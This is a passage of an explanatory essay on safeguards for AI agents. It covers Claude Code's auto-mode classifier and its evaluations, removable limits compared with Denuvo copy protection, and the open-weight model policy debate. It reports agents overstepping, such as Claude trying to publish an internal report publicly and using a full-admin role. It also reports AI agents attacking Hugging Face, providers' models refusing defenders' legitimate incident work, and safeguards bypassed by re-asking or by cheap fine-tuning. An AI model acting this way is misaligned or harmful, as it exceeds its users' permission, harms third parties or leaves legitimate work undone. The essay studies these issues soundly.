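In many sessions, the server now sends the model's proposed command together with the classifier's verdict on it, and Claude Code, on the user's laptop, runs or blocks the command. As with Google's safety warnings, the client enforces the verdict, so a user could modify Claude Code to ignore it. But she would be removing her own protection, and she can already leave auto mode by pressing two keys.

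The agent can't ignore the verdict as long as it can't alter Claude Code. The greater danger is that the verdict gets lost. Some companies route their staff's traffic through a gateway, their own server, which may shorten or rewrite replies. If Claude Code expects a verdict on an action and can't find or read one, it denies the action. After ten replies in a row without a verdict, it can end the agent's turn. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying by default in 1975, so that a failure in the mechanism causes a refusal, which somebody will notice, rather than unnoticed access.

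If the server doesn't review the session at all, for instance because a gateway has removed the request for a review, Anthropic's Claude Code sends the actions to a classifier in separate requests. The user can also choose this arrangement with a setting.

### Testing the reviewer against people

To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work on a programming task with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

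The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89 per cent. Readers can calculate from the published counts how many of the same commands both stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If auto mode and a tired human reviewer had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

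Testers also became less careful as they went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the result to justify a change that makes the product more convenient. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. A programmer protecting her own files would probably refuse more than 13.6 per cent, though the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. These effects probably don't explain the whole gap.

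The 89 per cent figure is harder to apply to real work, because it depends on the choice of commands, and these were clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it missed 17 per cent. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate test in which automated reviewers also missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

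Outside companies also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even with every check switched off, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves.

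Anthropic also had another model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of the sessions in auto mode. However, users had chosen the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work.

Auto mode is clearly an improvement for someone who had been running the agent with no checks. Anthropic conceded in March that it might be worse for someone who reads every command carefully, and in August the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

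## What a removable limit is still worth

Anyone using Claude Code can leave auto mode by pressing two keys, but auto mode still protects the many people who stay in it. A check can therefore still be useful even if a determined person can get round it. Its value depends on who removes it and how much harm those people can then do.

### Protection that fails and still pays

Game publishers pay for Denuvo even though they expect pirates to break it. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated what publishers gain from it. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Few publishers disclose sales, so he estimated sales from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of people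 playing.

Comparing sales of cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because pirates might crack the most popular games first. Volckmann checked for such a pattern and, according to TechSpot, found that popularity, price and genre did not predict how soon a game was cracked. He could therefore treat the timing of a crack as effectively random and attribute the difference in sales to piracy.

A game's weekly revenue was about 19 per cent lower on average after a crack appeared. A game cracked in its first week lost about a fifth of its total revenue, while one that stayed uncracked for 12 weeks lost almost nothing, because few people were still buying it by then. heise online's *Games* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for longer than three months.

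Reviews and player counts are only a rough guide to sales. All 86 games also started out with Denuvo, so the study measures what a publisher loses when the protection fails, but not how many customers avoided the game because of Denuvo. Still, the protection seems to have been worth a good deal of money if it failed late, even though nearly everyone expected it to fail. By the same estimate, the bypasses of early 2026, which appeared within hours, destroyed most of that value.

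A removable check can also expose the people who remove it, as MITRE points out for web forms. Suppose a provider's own harness stops after 50 steps, and the provider's server checks for requests past that limit. If a 51st request arrives in the same session, somebody has probably altered the harness, and the provider can review the account. This would catch only careless users, since a careful one would start a new session after 50 steps. It also can't catch someone running downloaded weights at home, because they send the developer nothing.

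### A million users, one in a thousand

A simple model with invented numbers shows when partial protection is enough. A million people use an agent that must stop and ask before any drastic step. One in a thousand removes this limit, so 1,000 people run the agent without it.

Without the limit, accidents in which the agent deletes or buys the wrong thing cost one user in a hundred $500 a year, or $5 million in total. If the limit prevents all such accidents for users who keep it, only the 1,000 who remove it are at risk. They can expect ten accidents a year, costing $5,000 in total.

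Now suppose that ten of the million want to use the agent to attack a city's water supply. Each has an even chance of succeeding if the agent works without stopping, and a single success is a disaster. Without the limit, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 per cent. Somebody planning an attack has a much stronger reason than most people to remove the limit, so the 1,000 people who remove it are not a random sample of users. A random sample of that size would probably include none of the ten, and the chance of disaster would be about 0.5 per cent. But if only one of the ten has the skill to remove the limit, the chance is 50 per cent, and if five have it, the chance is 97 per cent.

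Then somebody publishes a free tool that removes the limit with one click. The removal rate rises to one in 50, and all ten attackers use the tool.

| Invented case | Users without the limit | Yearly cost of accidents | Chance of a successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 1,000,000 | $5 million | 99.9% |
| Limit that takes skill to remove | 1,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| Limit with a free removal tool | 20,000 | $100,000 | 99.9% |

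The tool makes accidents 20 times as costly, but the limit still prevents 98 per cent of them. The limit no longer provides any protection against the attack.

Most everyday trouble that agents cause resembles the accidents. Anthropic describes three cases in which auto mode stopped Claude inside the company. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude issued commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Nobody wanted these outcomes, and the total harm from such mistakes grows with the number of people who run agents unchecked.

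The attack resembles the case of an agent that someone deliberately sends to attack other people's systems, where one success may be enough. Petty fraud lies somewhere in between. The people who commit it want the limit gone, but each does limited damage, so a limit that deters the laziest half would prevent much of the harm.

One in a thousand is much too low an estimate of the removal rate for approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and the share of command-line users who had written a rule to skip some prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If a quarter of the million users in the model removed the limit, accidents would cost $1.25 million a year. That is still three quarters less than without the limit, but the result suggests that a developer worried about accidents should work on making the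 limit less annoying before making it harder to remove.

Free tools can also remove a model's safety training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed it. People published about 89 of these a month for 22 months. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command, and people published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of publishers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. These counts rely on an AI classifier whose accuracy 10a Labs did not measure, but the increase is probably too large to be a classification error.

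The number of applications built on such models began to climb several months before the tool came out, as models became easier to install on an ordinary computer. This is what one would expect if everyone can use the same copy of a model with its safeguards removed. Once a few good copies exist, a tool for making more adds little, and the number of people who use them depends mainly on how easy they are to run.

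### Where the comparison with copy protection fails

Each person who pirates a game costs its publisher at most one sale. Piracy therefore resembles the accidents in the model, and a publisher can accept a protection that stops most people for a few months. Denuvo's success is weak evidence of whether a similar protection would be good enough against an attack that only one person has to carry out.

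In some respects, the comparison with copy protection makes the outlook for AI limits seem worse than it is. A pirate with an unprotected copy of a film has everything he wanted, but someone with a model whose limits have been removed still needs skill, time and computing power to accomplish something with it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, shows that a model can fall well short of completing an attack even when it doesn't refuse. The institute had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model the institute had tested on cyber tasks, kept pace with one of Anthropic's leading models up to step 11 and then stalled. Refusals didn't cause the stall, but the institute could not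 tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

The cost of computing is a weaker barrier than it looks, because attackers can rent what they need. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at such a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

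Most people also have more reason to want a free film than a model without limits. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models with their safeguards removed among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, under 2 per cent. This is a share of files, not users, so it is only a rough indication. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications using such models and judged a quarter of them to be openly malicious. The rest, such as chatbots and document-processing programs, could serve honest or harmful purposes.

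But copy protection also makes the outlook seem better than it is, because a publisher needs to protect a game for only about 12 weeks, while released weights stay useful for much longer. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked researchers' use of 62 language models, counting only papers in which a model helped produce the results. Models released in 2019 took about four years to reach peak use, and those released in 2023 took 18 months, which is still more than six times as long as Denuvo has to protect a game.

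Scientists move on to newer models because they want better results. An attacker can keep using an old model for as long as it works, though it may become less useful as his targets improve their defences.

Denuvo often delayed pirates for months, but tamper resistance currently gives a model's developer very little time. Keeping the weights on a server gives more. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

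### Do restrictions bind the wrong people?

The old dispute over whether developers should release model weights at all intensified in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. By early August, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of releasing weights. OpenAI signed it, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter that his company had never called for a ban.

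Supporters of open weights argue that restrictions mainly bind people who obey them. They gained an example that same month, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff first sent the attackers' commands to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

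The attack came from closed models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models drove it, while Anthropic's models refused much of the defenders' work. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for an internal test of their hacking skills. The attacker therefore had fewer restrictions than the defenders.

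Outsiders can subvert closed models too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. He expects restrictions on open weights to push people towards informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can audit what they do. As evidence that people evade such rules, he cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. That is a good reason to doubt that people will obey a written ban, although most of those employees were presumably trying to get their work done.

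The best argument for safeguards on a closed model is that the provider can still act after they fail. If an attacker needs ten attempts, the provider has ten chances to notice him. A provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and withdraw the altered model, because both are on its own servers. It can also loosen its safeguards for defenders whose identity it has checked, a form of tiered access that Mishcon de Reya recommends. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

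This reply works well for threats from outsiders, but it doesn't account for OpenAI having loosened the limits itself. A check on a provider's server can't protect the public from the provider, so the letter's warning that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect still holds. However, publishing the weights would not have stopped OpenAI from running that test.

### A release that nobody can undo

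Opponents of releasing the most capable models rely instead on the fact, conceded in the letter, that the developer permanently loses all control over the weights once they are out. 10a Labs found that after an account that had published 936 repackaged copies of stripped models disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of those models were still circulating elsewhere.

A developer who withholds a harmless model can publish it later, but one who publishes a dangerous model can't take it back. While nobody knows how dangerous a model is, waiting keeps both choices open. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because models keep improving. It proposes that developers open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe.

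Supporters of open weights can answer that one developer's caution doesn't keep a capability unavailable for long. If a rival publishes a comparable model six months later, the first developer has delayed access by six months, and Mishcon de Reya doubts that closed weights change the long-term outcome. Withholding a model also has drawbacks that may be hard to reverse. The letter warns against leaving critical technology in the hands of a few providers. AISI acknowledges that an open-weight model gives its users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A hospital or university that has built its work around a closed model has no such assurance.

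Both sides have money at stake. Axios notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. The letter's signatories include Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell the chips and computing time that people need to run open-weight models.

The two sides are closer on policy than their slogans suggest. Amodei agrees that banning American companies from using open weights would not stop the people he worries about, since criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US businesses. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. The letter also calls for rigorous evaluation, but with protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

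Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for accidents, which start small and leave time to respond. It is much harder to defend when one person could cause a catastrophe, because the first demonstrated harm might be the catastrophe. The letter argues that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses, and in software a few months' head start may be enough for much of that work. Amodei fears that biology is different because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.
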